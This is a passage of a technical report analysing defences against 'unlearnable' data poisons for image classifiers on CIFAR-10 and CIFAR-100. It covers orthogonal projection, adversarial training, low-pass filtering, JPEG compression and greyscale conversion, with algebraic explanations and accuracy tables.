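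The projection also removed the 3 units of q that belonged to the picture itself. Two clean images that differ only along q become identical, which is why the method reduces accuracy somewhat even when there is no poison.

### Why the weights resemble the perturbations

The perturbation enters the weights at the very first step of training. Suppose that the classes are equally large, that the weights start at zero, and that the trainer takes one gradient step on the whole dataset with learning rate η. The model starts by giving every class a probability of 1/K, and the step changes the weights for class k to

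w_k = (η/K)(m_k − m)

where m_k is the average poisoned image in class k and m is the average over the whole dataset. Natural content varies from image to image, so much of it cancels in the average. The perturbation δ_k is the same in every image and survives in full. The weights therefore contain δ_k, less the average of all K perturbations, plus a blurred picture of how the class differs naturally from the others.

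Further training shifts the balance towards the perturbation. Weight on natural content helps with some images and hurts with others, while weight on the pattern helps with every image in the class. A proposition in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives the ideal end point for two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and means μ⁰ and μ¹. The best linear weights are then

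w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁰ − μ¹)

If the features are independent, each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance. For example, a natural feature with a difference of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04 gets a weight of 5. A perturbation that creates a difference of only 0.06, in a direction where photographs have a variance of 0.001, gets a weight of 60.

This formula also shows that w must point in a somewhat different direction from δ, because dividing by the variance exaggerates the parts of the pattern that lie where photographs vary little. Even a small error in direction leaves part of the perturbation in place. Suppose that the linear fit in the example above had found (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between the two is 0.96, yet projection would turn the perturbation into (0, −0.168, 0.224), which has a length of 0.28. Every image in the class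 would still carry this same remainder, which is more than a quarter of the original perturbation. That is not negligible, since Zhu and colleagues' linear model still fitted 89% of images with a sixteen-region pattern at a quarter of the usual budget.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues keep the linear fit short. For CIFAR-10 they train for 20 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 5 and 8, so the weights hardly change in the last dozen epochs. They found that longer training often made the results worse, and suggest overfitting as a possible reason. The mathematics of logistic regression supports this explanation. When a linear rule can separate the images, continued training slowly turns the weights towards the rule with the widest margin, which is a weighted sum of the images closest to the boundary. The weights then reflect those particular images more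 and the shared pattern less.

### Whether to project the test images

The paper's algorithm takes a poisoned training set and returns a recovered one. The paper does not specify whether the test images were also projected, so its accuracy figures could have come from projected or unprojected test images.

Projecting the test images would be the natural choice. The matrix I − QQᵀ does not depend on an image's label, so the trainer can apply it to any new image. Without this step, the training and test images would differ systematically. In the three-dimensional example, the network would be trained on (2, −0.8, 0.6) but tested on (2, 1, 3), a difference three times as large as the perturbation. Because the training images would not vary along q, the network could not learn how to treat that direction. Random crops and flips would reduce the problem slightly, because they shift pixels after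 the projection, which gives the training images small components along the removed directions again.

A trainer who projects at test time has to keep Q and apply it before every prediction. For CIFAR-10, Q contains 30,720 numbers, which adds little to the storage needed for a network with millions of weights.

### Why subtracting the average image fails

Averaging the images in a class is a simpler way to expose a shared pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that the average images reveal the blocks of the linearly separable synthetic patterns (LSP) and the altered pixel of the one-pixel shortcut, but mixed with a blurred picture of the class. Subtracting each class's average from its images before training gave 13.05% clean test accuracy on LSP data, against 87.99% for projection, and 12.62% on the one-pixel shortcut, against 87.94%.

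A line of algebra explains the failure. If μ_k is the average clean image of class k, the average poisoned image is μ_k + δ_k, and the subtraction gives

(x + δ_k) − (μ_k + δ_k) = x − μ_k

Subtracting the class average removes the original perturbation but adds a new one, −μ_k, to every image in the class, and this new perturbation is far larger than 8/255. The trainer also cannot make the same change to the test images, because choosing which average to subtract requires knowing the label. Projection avoids both problems because it treats every class the same way.

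### Recovery on CIFAR-10

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared projection with adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst small perturbation of each image. They searched for that perturbation in three gradient steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images. The network reached 94.37% when trained on clean data with no defence.

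| Poison | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Orthogonal projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| Four regions | 10.32 | 85.74 | 86.87 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 84.85 | 82.21 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
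| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 87.07 | 25.83 |
| Error-maximising noise (adversarial poisoning) | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |

Projection gives higher accuracy than adversarial training on all four class-wise poisons, by 1 to 4 percentage points on three of them and by 76 points on the one-pixel shortcut. The one-pixel shortcut makes a far larger change than the perturbations that adversarial training prepares a network for. Projection removes almost all of the effect of random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise, returning accuracy to about the level it gives on clean data.

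Orthogonal projection works against the one-pixel shortcut even though that poison does not add a fixed vector. Suppose the poisoner has made one pixel white in every truck image. The linear model's weights for trucks then concentrate on that pixel, with roughly equal weight on red, green and blue. Removing this direction from every image in the dataset removes the pixel's brightness and leaves only its tint. White, grey and black all become the same value there, so the pixel no longer distinguishes the trucks.

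Projection's advantage over adversarial training depends on the network. With a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, adversarial training was slightly better on class-wise error-minimising noise (76.35% against 76.01%) and clearly better on four regions (75.96% against 67.20%). Projection kept its large lead only on the one-pixel shortcut (72.80% against 10.17%).

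Projection takes much less computation in either case. Three gradient steps per batch roughly quadruple the computation needed for training, whereas projection adds only the linear fit and one pass over the data. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* reports 229 minutes for adversarial training with ten steps and 16 minutes for ordinary classifier training.

According to the same paper, the projection method also uses strong augmentation and CutMix in the final training, because projection does not remove all of the perturbation. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels to match. If so, projection may not account for all of the recovered accuracy. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CutMix without projection gives 76.40% accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut but only 20.89% on LSP. The LSP result must therefore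 come mostly from projection, while much of the one-pixel result could come from augmentation.

### Poisons that projection does not remove

Projection fails when the images in a class do not share a vector. Autoregressive noise is the clearest case, because no fixed set of pixel weights responds to it. When the linear model was trained on data poisoned with this noise, its weights looked much like those from clean data. Projection then removed some ordinary image content but left the poison in place, and accuracy fell from 13.77% to 13.03%.

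Error-maximising noise and robust error-minimising noise also gave weights that resembled the clean ones. Both methods compute a separate perturbation for each image, using a network's response to that image. Perturbations within a class share some structure, since a linear model can separate the classes from the perturbations alone, but this structure is too weak to stand out once the perturbations are added to the images.

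Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the failures to the poisoned images not being linearly separable, unlike the bare perturbations. This fits the three poisons above but not sample-wise error-minimising noise, which they also list among the failures. Their linear model fitted 100% of those images, yet projection recovered only 65.17% accuracy, so linear separability is not enough for projection to work. A linear rule can classify every image using a component that the perturbations within a class share. Removing that component leaves the differences between those perturbations, which class-wise poisons don't have because they apply the same perturbation to every image in a class.

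The result for the one-pixel shortcut combined with error-minimising noise is harder to interpret. The paper's text describes the noise as class-wise, but its tables list the dataset as sample-wise. Projection handles the one-pixel shortcut and class-wise noise well separately, so the low figure of 39.43% fits the sample-wise reading better. The pixel may also keep the linear model from learning the noise. Because the pixel can change by the full brightness range, the model can bring its loss close to zero with the pixel alone, and the remaining gradients may be too small for the weights to pick up the faint noise. In that case, a second round of fitting and projection might help.

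### Later tests

Two groups have since run the method on a wide range of poisons. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the published code with its default settings to 13 versions of CIFAR-10. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested it on another 13, seven of which overlap with the first set, and averaged over three random seeds. They also tried VGG-19, an older convolutional network. The table sets their results for projection beside the original ones:

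| Poison | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, ResNet-18 (%) | Hapuarachchi and colleagues, ResNet-18 (%) | Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 (%) | Wang and colleagues, VGG-19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shortcut | 87.94 | 88.10 | 88.98 | 86.48 |
| LSP | 87.99 | 87.90 | 89.73 | 87.63 |
| NTGA | 82.21 | 61.54 | – | – |
| Error-minimising noise | 65.17 | 69.18 | 64.37 | 80.59 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.83 | 34.78 | 30.18 | 32.48 |
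| Autoregressive | 13.03 | 25.59 | 29.45 | 15.73 |
| Error-maximising noise | 14.74 | 75.57 | 46.35 | 52.96 |

The later papers reproduce the successes on the one-pixel shortcut and LSP almost to the percentage point. They also reproduce the failures on autoregressive and robust error-minimising noise, although the exact figures vary more. They do not always say which version of error-minimising noise they used, but the ResNet-18 results suggest the sample-wise one.

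Error-maximising noise is the exception. Its results range from 14.74% to 75.57%, and *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* reports 53.46%. The groups probably used different versions of the poison. Without any defence, Wang and colleagues measured 31.41%, whereas the original test measured 7.96%, so Wang and colleagues had a weaker version. Hapuarachchi and colleagues took their undefended figure of 6% from the paper that introduced the poison, so the strength of their own copy is unknown. Projection fails on some versions of this poison, but the evidence does not show that it fails on all of them.

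The new class-wise cases fit the explanation so far. Hapuarachchi and colleagues obtained 89.1% on class-wise hypocritical perturbations, another kind of noise that lowers a model's loss. Wang and colleagues obtained 89.39% on universal random perturbations, which give each class one random pattern.

Orthogonal projection does not work against every class-wise poison. Against class-specific blurring, Wang and colleagues measured 25.48% accuracy without a defence and 28.66% after projection. A linear model can fit nearly all of the blurred images, but blurring leaves no shared vector for projection to remove. A trainer who sees a near-perfect linear fit therefore knows that something is wrong with the data, but not whether projection will fix it.

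The outcome can also depend on the network. On DH, a poison from 2024, projection gave 82.67% with ResNet-18 and 17.53% with VGG-19. The ResNet-18 result had a standard deviation of 8 points across the three seeds. A single training run is therefore an unreliable way to judge a projected dataset.

### Larger and mixed perturbations

A poisoner can weaken projection by making the pattern larger. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* tested LSP with a Euclidean norm of 4.0 per image, about three times the limit in the original projection experiments. Accuracy after projection was 44.48%, about half the original figure. If projection misses a fixed share of a pattern, tripling the pattern's size triples the amount left behind. LSP also varies slightly from image to image, and that variation grows with the pattern. A larger pattern also makes the changes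 to the images more visible.

Wang and colleagues propose a poison that combines a pattern shared across each class with one specific to each image. The class pattern is a fixed colour shift, which adds one number to the red channel, one to the green and one to the blue. The image pattern is a perturbation, limited to 8/255, that pushes the image's features towards those of a different class. ResNet-18 reached 13.26% accuracy without a defence and 12.81% after projection.

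The colour shifts are class-wise and additive, and a trainer who knew about them could remove them easily. However many classes there are, all the shifts lie in the space spanned by uniform red, uniform green and uniform blue. The individual perturbations would remain. An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. Normalising the colour channels of each image, which cancels a uniform shift, and then applying JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97%, compared with 28.88% for JPEG compression alone.

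Projection also fails on the poison from Cai and colleagues, whose generator computes a new perturbation from each image. They report 10.50% accuracy after projection, about the level of random guessing. Their figures for four older poisons match the 2023 results to the last digit, so they are not an independent check of those results.

By contrast, the perturbations that Liu and colleagues make with a linear classifier should be easy to project away, because they are probably almost identical within a class. Each update step is as large as the whole budget of 8/255, so a few steps in the same direction push a pixel to its limit regardless of its random starting value.

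### Replacing projection with nonlinear changes

Hapuarachchi and colleagues propose a different treatment for perturbations that a linear model cannot find. They add altered copies of the poisoned images to the training set, which grows to as much as six times its original size. Some copies have their bright areas expanded or shrunk, others are blurred, and others have one colour channel copied into all three. They try one alteration at a time, retrain the network, and keep the new copies only if accuracy on clean test images improves.

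This gave 85.66% on autoregressive noise, compared with 25.59% for projection, and 86.21% on robust error-minimising noise, compared with 34.78%. The two methods did about the same on the one-pixel shortcut, at 87.76% and 88.10%.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The new method chooses its alterations by the accuracy they give on the clean test set, which projection never uses. In practice, a trainer may have no clean images. For most of the poisons, the new method also starts from a VGG network already trained on ImageNet, while the projection results come from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Pretraining can defeat a poison almost by itself. On the class-wise hypocritical perturbations, the pretrained network reached 79.77% accuracy with no alterations, whereas ordinary training with the poison's published code gave 18.59%. The experiments do not show how much of the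 gain on autoregressive noise comes from the altered images and how much from pretraining.

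## What projection removes from clean data

Projection brought the best CIFAR-10 results to about 90% accuracy. Clean data treated in the same way also ends up at about 90%, so the results could hardly have been higher. Projection limits accuracy in this way whether or not the data was poisoned, and the loss is modest on CIFAR-10 but very large on CIFAR-100.

### Counting the deleted dimensions

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that their method removes K dimensions from the data, one per class. That is 10 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, or 0.3%. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and a hundred classes, so it loses 100 dimensions, or 3.3%. (K is strictly an upper limit. Each gradient step changes the K weight vectors by amounts that add up to zero, so vectors that all start at zero span at most K − 1 dimensions.)

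These percentages would be a fair guide if the directions were random. A random direction holds on average 1/3,072 of the variance in a set of images, so removing 100 random directions would remove about 3.3% of the variance and probably barely change accuracy.

The linear model's directions are far from random, because training selects them for how well they predict the label. They may also hold much more of the images' variance than random directions would. Photographs vary mostly in smooth, large-scale ways, such as overall brightness or a light top above a dark bottom. Suppose that the variance along the j-th most variable direction is proportional to 1/j, which is roughly true of natural photographs. The top 10 of 3,072 directions then hold 34% of the variance, and the top 100 hold 60%. Linear weights from clean data look like blurred versions of the classes, so they probably overlap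 a good deal with these smooth directions. The overlap won't be exact, so 60% is an upper limit, but the true share could still be many times the 3.3% expected from random directions.

### The cost in accuracy

Two groups have measured how projection affects clean data. The table also includes adversarial training on the same clean data because it is the main alternative to projection.

| Clean data and network | Measured by | Ordinary training (%) | After projection (%) | Points lost | Adversarial training (%) |
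|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 94.37 | 90.16 | 4.21 | 87.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | *Purify Unlearnable Examples* | 94.57 | 86.78 | 7.79 | 85.17 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 84.99 | 74.14 | 10.85 | 76.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 74.14 | 26.78 | 47.36 | 59.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | *Purify Unlearnable Examples* | 77.61 | 33.12 | 44.49 | 59.65 |

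The two groups agree fairly well, although *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* reports accuracy at the last epoch and adds strong augmentation and CutMix.

The vision transformer lost more than twice as many points as ResNet-18 in the same experiments, although projection deletes at most ten dimensions in both cases. The loss evidently depends on how a network uses the deleted content. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't explain the difference.

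The accuracy lost by projecting clean data also seems to limit what projection can recover from a poison. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a best CIFAR-10 result for projection of 90.09%, on a poison called Provably Unlearnable Examples. Training on projected clean data gives almost exactly the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, projected clean data gives such low accuracy that even removing a poison perfectly might leave the trainer with a poor model.

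### Why poisoned CIFAR-100 can come out ahead of clean

The CIFAR-100 results contain an apparent paradox. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the clean set and on four poisoned versions:

| CIFAR-100 training data | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.14 | 59.23 | 26.78 |
| Class-wise random noise | 1.30 | 58.83 | 51.23 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 1.72 | 60.31 | 41.83 |
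| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 8.11 | 58.29 | 28.44 |
| Error-maximising noise | 5.93 | 57.60 | 25.24 |

After projection, models trained on the two class-wise poisoned sets scored 24 and 15 points higher than those trained on the clean set. The number of deleted dimensions can't explain these gaps, because it is about 100 in every row.

The most likely explanation is that the linear model finds different directions in clean and poisoned data. In clean data, only the content of the pictures predicts the label, so the weights capture that content and projection removes it. In class-wise poisoned data, the perturbation predicts the label far better than the content does, so the weights mostly capture the perturbation and projection removes mostly that, which the trainer doesn't want anyway.

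Deleting random noise should damage the pictures least. A hundred random ±ε patterns span nearly random directions, so deleting them should remove only about 3.3% of the variance in the pictures. This fits the order of the results, with random noise first, error-minimising noise second and clean data third. But if projection had deleted only the noise, accuracy should have returned to about 74%. It reached only 51%, so the weights probably still contained a good deal of picture content.

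The other two poisons fit the same explanation. Both are sample-wise, so they have no shared pattern to attract the weights, and both ended up within two points of projected clean data.

The paradox has not shown up elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 did about equally well after projection with class-wise random noise (90.37%) and with clean data (90.16%). The second group's CIFAR-100 results also show little sign of it:

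| CIFAR-100 training data | No defence (%) | Projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.61 | 33.12 |
| LSP | 2.91 | 34.61 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 12.56 | 30.40 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 12.30 | 29.54 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 16.80 | 31.06 |
| Error-maximising noise | 13.44 | 29.90 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 4.66 | 32.03 |
| Autoregressive | 2.71 | 30.09 |

(Self-ensemble protection is another sample-wise poison, which uses several checkpoints from one training run. The table calls the error-minimising noise sample-wise because its CIFAR-10 results suggest that version.)

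The one-pixel shortcut is class-wise, and deleting the hundred or so altered pixels should barely reduce accuracy, yet accuracy was slightly below that of projected clean data. LSP, whose perturbations are nearly identical within a class, gained only 1.5 points. The linear fit in this experiment may have picked up more picture content, or the strong augmentation in the final training may have made all the results more alike. The experiment included neither of the two poisons that produced the paradox, so it doesn't contradict the original numbers, but it suggests that the effect depends on the poison or the training settings.

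Li and colleagues also projected CIFAR-100 images poisoned with class-specific blurring and trained four networks on them. Projection raised average accuracy from 13.42% to 18.33%, with individual networks reaching between 14.59% and 23.02%. Projection also fails to remove this poison on CIFAR-10, so the low accuracy here is probably due to both the remaining poison and the image information that projection deletes.

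### Other explanations for the CIFAR-100 loss

Overfitting by the linear model could explain part of the damage. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained the linear model for 60 epochs on CIFAR-100, against 20 on CIFAR-10, and kept the full learning rate for the first 30 epochs instead of the first 5. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Both differences make it easier for the weights to fit peculiarities of individual images.

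Overfitting could also produce the paradox. When the data contain a class-wise pattern, the linear model's loss soon falls close to zero, and the gradients become small before the weights have fitted much else. On clean CIFAR-100, the loss stays high and the weights keep changing. Still, removing directions that describe a few odd images should hurt a network less than removing directions that describe a whole class, so overfitting seems unlikely to explain most of a 47-point drop. Repeating the experiment with a linear model trained for less time would help show how much overfitting contributes.

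A mismatch between training and test images is harder to rule out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do not specify whether they projected the test images. If they did not, the test images still contained up to 100 directions that projection had removed from the training images. The harm would depend on how much the test images vary along those directions. They vary a lot along smooth directions learned from clean data and little along random noise, so a mismatch would produce the same ranking of results as a loss of information.

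If accuracy falls because the training images are projected and the test images are not, projecting the test images too would recover much of the loss with little extra computation. Nothing done at test time would help if projection has removed information the network needed to learn from. Training one network on projected clean CIFAR-100 and testing it on both the projected and unprojected test sets would distinguish the two causes.

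### When the learned direction is tilted

Projection can also damage the class signal without fully removing the poison. Suppose that an image has three values. The natural difference between trucks and cats lies along axis 1, and the perturbation lies along axis 3:

s = (1, 0, 0) and p = (0, 0, 1)

The ideal direction to remove is (0, 0, 1), which would delete p and leave s untouched. But the linear model's weights contain some of both, because both predict the label. Say that it learns q = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Projection then gives

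s − 0.6q = (0.64, 0, −0.48), with length 0.8

p − 0.8q = (−0.48, 0, 0.36), with length 0.6

After projection, the signal keeps 80% of its length and the perturbation keeps 60%. Both now lie along u = (0.8, 0, −0.6), pointing in opposite directions. They were perpendicular before, so a network could in principle have told them apart. Now it can't, because an image with a units of signal and b units of perturbation becomes (0.8a − 0.6b)u, and the single number 0.8a − 0.6b doesn't determine both a and b.

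The effect on accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation. Let trucks have a signal of +1 and cats −1, with perturbations of the same signs:

- **Perturbation of size 1.** A poisoned truck becomes 0.2u and a poisoned cat −0.2u. A clean truck becomes 0.8u, on the same side as the poisoned trucks, so the network classifies it correctly.
- **Perturbation of size 2.** A poisoned truck becomes −0.4u and a poisoned cat 0.4u. A clean truck still becomes 0.8u, which is now on the cats' side, so the network gets every clean image wrong.

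A second round of projection would not help, because the only direction left is u, and removing it would delete the signal along with the perturbation.

Real images have thousands of other directions, so the overlap is usually partial. If s and p are perpendicular unit vectors and q has components α along s and β along p, the remainders of s and p after projection have an inner product of −αβ, so they overlap whenever q mixes the two. A linear fit to poisoned images will probably mix them to some extent, because its first gradient step already contains both the perturbation and the natural difference between the classes.

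The overlap between signal and unwanted variation depends on how the data are represented. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify blood cells, with a penalty that discourages variation within a class along the directions that carry the class signal. They corrupted the images with blur and other distortions and found the main directions in which the learned features of the corrupted images differed from those of the clean ones. In networks trained with the penalty, these directions were largely separate from the class signal, and projecting them out raised accuracy substantially.

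A trainer who projects raw pixels has neither of these advantages. Nothing has separated the perturbation and the picture content into different directions, and the trainer has no clean copies for measuring the perturbation alone.

### Whether larger images suffer less

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that losing K dimensions may not matter for high-resolution images, which have tens of thousands of them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so projection with a hundred classes would remove only 0.07% of them.

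The percentage of dimensions deleted is as poor a guide to how much content is lost here as it was for CIFAR-100. Suppose a trainer enlarges every CIFAR-100 image to 224 × 224 by replacing each pixel with a 7 × 7 block of the same colour. The percentage falls from 3.3% to 0.07%, but the images contain no new information. If the linear model learns enlarged versions of the same weights, projection deletes the same content as before.

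There are better reasons to think the suggestion could be right. A high-resolution photograph contains fine detail that a small one lacks. If the deleted directions are mostly smooth, that detail survives, and a network could learn from fur and bark instead of broad patches of colour. A class-wise pattern also stands out more from the picture as the number of pixels grows, so the linear model should find its direction more accurately and with less tilt. This second advantage applies only to poisoned data, because clean data contain no such pattern.

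When images are large, a dataset may have fewer images than each image has dimensions. A linear model can then fit the labels of clean images perfectly, and its weights may describe individual training images more than classes. It isn't clear whether deleting the directions given by those weights would do more or less damage.

Nobody seems to have tested the suggestion. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a 100-class ImageNet subset in their study of learned features, but report projection only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* includes projection in its comparisons on those two datasets but not in its comparison on 224 × 224 images. Wang and colleagues report projection for CIFAR-10 but not for their 224 × 224 images, and Li and colleagues report it for both CIFAR datasets but not for images of 64 × 64 or 224 × 224 pixels.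 A direct test would shrink one set of clean photographs to several sizes and measure the loss from projection at each size, keeping the number of classes fixed.

### Testing before projecting

A false alarm is therefore expensive, and how expensive depends on the dataset. Suppose that a trainer thinks there is a probability π that a dataset carries class-wise random noise, and has to decide whether to project it without testing. Projection gains G points if the noise is there and loses L points if it isn't, so it pays on average when

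π > L / (L + G)

For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, L is 4.21 and G is 80.34, so projection is worthwhile even if the chance of poisoning is only 5%. For CIFAR-100, L is 47.36 and G is 49.93, so the chance of poisoning would have to be at least 49%. Adversarial training would be the better choice on CIFAR-100 when it isn't known whether the data is poisoned. It lowers accuracy on clean data by 15 points and gives about 59% accuracy whether or not the data is poisoned, though it needs far more computation.

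It makes more sense to test for a poison before projecting, and the first step of projection already provides a test. That step fits a linear model, whose training accuracy is a strong clue to whether the images are poisoned. Zhu and colleagues' linear model fitted only about a third of clean CIFAR-100 images but nearly all of the class-wise poisoned ones, so a trainer who sees a figure near one third can leave the images unchanged.

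With a modest number of images known to be clean, the trainer could check more directly by training one network on the original data and another on the projected data, then comparing their accuracy on the clean images. With 500 such images, the margin of error on each accuracy is about four percentage points, small enough to detect differences like those on CIFAR-100. Held-out images from the suspect dataset would not work because they contain the same patterns.

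The linear test is least reliable for small collections of large photographs. Nobody has measured how much projection reduces accuracy on such datasets when they are clean, so a trainer who relied on the test alone could project clean photographs and lose an unknown amount of accuracy.

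## Low-pass filtering and image compression

Projection uses the suspect data to find the directions to delete, but a trainer can also choose them in advance, usually those that carry an image's fine detail. People barely notice this detail, and some poisons depend on it. In papers on this approach, "spectral" refers to spatial frequencies, not to the singular values used in spectral signatures.

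### Spatial frequencies

Spatial frequencies describe how quickly brightness varies from place to place in an image. A sky that slowly fades towards the horizon has low frequencies, while a picket fence has high ones. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of N × N pixels, with value x(a, b) in column a and row b, the wave with u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it has the coefficient

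X(u, v) = Σ_a Σ_b x(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

where i is the square root of −1. The size of this complex number gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's position. The inverse transform adds the waves together again and recovers the image exactly.

A low-pass filter computes an image's frequency coefficients, sets those above a cut-off frequency to zero and applies the inverse transform. Cai and colleagues scale frequency so that 1 is the highest along either axis, or 16 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. Their usual cut-off of 0.5 keeps 197 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel.

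The filter is itself an orthogonal projection, and at this cut-off it deletes 2,481 of the 3,072 dimensions. Yet it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by only 4.25 points, from 94.66% to 90.41%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues lost almost the same amount, 4.21 points, by deleting ten learned directions. On CIFAR-100, the filter lowered accuracy by 13 points, while their projection lowered it by more than 40.

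Because the filter is linear, a filtered poisoned image is the filtered picture plus the filtered perturbation. A class-wise perturbation therefore stays identical across its class, and the filter can only weaken it. The amount that survives at a cut-off of 0.5 follows from the shape of the pattern:

- **Random noise at every pixel** has equal energy at all frequencies on average, so the filter keeps about 19% of it.
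- **Four coloured regions** vary slowly across most of the image, so the filter keeps about 96% of their energy.
- **A single altered pixel** also has equal energy at all frequencies. The filter turns a change of 0.5 into a small blur with a peak of about 25/255, which is still three times the usual budget.

Energy is only a rough guide to the damage, because a network may rely on a small part of a pattern, such as the sharp border between two blocks.

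### How JPEG compression changes a perturbation

JPEG compression also removes fine detail, but it works on small blocks. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes the steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels, divide every channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, and rewrite each block as a sum of 64 cosine waves.
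3. Divide the coefficient of each wave by a fixed step size and round to the nearest whole number.

The quality setting determines the step sizes. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for a block's average and 99 for its finest detail. At quality 10, the steps are five times as large, capped at 255.

A perturbation of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale typically changes each brightness coefficient by about 5 if its sign is random at every pixel and in every colour. At JPEG quality 10, every quantisation step is at least 50, and most fine-detail coefficients of a photograph are near zero, so they round to zero with or without the perturbation. If the perturbation instead brightens a whole block by 8, it changes only the coefficient for the block's average, by 64, where the step is 80. Some images move to the next step and others don't, but the average shift over a class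 survives.

Each region of the four-regions poison covers exactly four JPEG blocks, so the poison only adds a flat shift to each block and should resist compression better than random noise. Kim and Sandoval-Segura point out that JPEG is harder to analyse than a filter, because removing fine detail from each small block also removes some low-frequency information from the whole image.

Researchers first used JPEG compression to defend against adversarial examples at test time. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that it often reversed the effect of small perturbations but failed as they grew. *Shield* (2018) attributes the successes to JPEG's rounding step, which suppresses high frequencies most. Its defence also picks the compression quality at random for each block.

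*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined what remains of the poison in training images after compression at quality 25. The poisons target image generators that learn a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the pixel changes clustered around two values. Afterwards, the differences from the clean images followed a bell curve, much like random error. Such errors carry no information about the label, but a class-wise pattern can still remain alongside them.

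### Greyscale and bit-depth reduction

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) brings together simple image treatments as a defence against poisoned training data, using greyscale conversion for low-frequency colour patterns and JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction for high-frequency patterns. Across 12 poisons on CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy to 81.73% on average.

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a weighted sum, usually 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. A pattern disappears if its changes cancel in this sum. A shift with a random sign in each colour keeps about two thirds of its size on average. Greyscale should still help against such a shift, because photographs vary less in colour than in brightness, and so a faint pattern is easier to learn from the colour.

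Liu and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.82% to 89.15% when the training data contained error-minimising noise, probably the sample-wise version. This was slightly above the 88.84% for clean greyscale images. With robust error-minimising noise, accuracy rose only from 23.24% to 69.35%. Sadasivan and colleagues found a similar 70.76% for the robust noise when they converted both training and test images. The conversion reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly, from 91.45% to 88.84% in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

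Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With two bits, the levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255. If pixel values are spread evenly, adding 8 to each pixel changes the rounded value of about one pixel in eleven, by 85, so the average change over many images is still 8. Rounding therefore leaves a class-wise pattern in the class average, although the rounding errors in any one image are about three times as large as the pattern.

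### Testing the low-pass claim

Cai and colleagues argue that existing poisons depend mainly on high frequencies and that their effectiveness "collapses" under low-pass filtering. They tested five earlier poisons. In their appendix, they classify error-minimising noise, LSP and Provably Unlearnable Examples as class-wise, meaning that perturbations within a class are similar. They classify transferable unlearnable examples and a poison based on game theory as sample-wise. LSP is sample-wise by the stricter definition used in this report.

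The table shows how much of the lost accuracy ResNet-18 regained with a cut-off of 0.5. A value of 0% means no improvement over undefended training, and 100% means the same accuracy as training on filtered clean data. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 10% | 42% | 11% |
| LSP | 53% | 36% | 17% |
| Provably Unlearnable Examples | 16% | 88% | 8% |
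| Transferable unlearnable examples | 52% | 93% | 15% |
| Game-theoretic poison | 37% | 53% | 8% |

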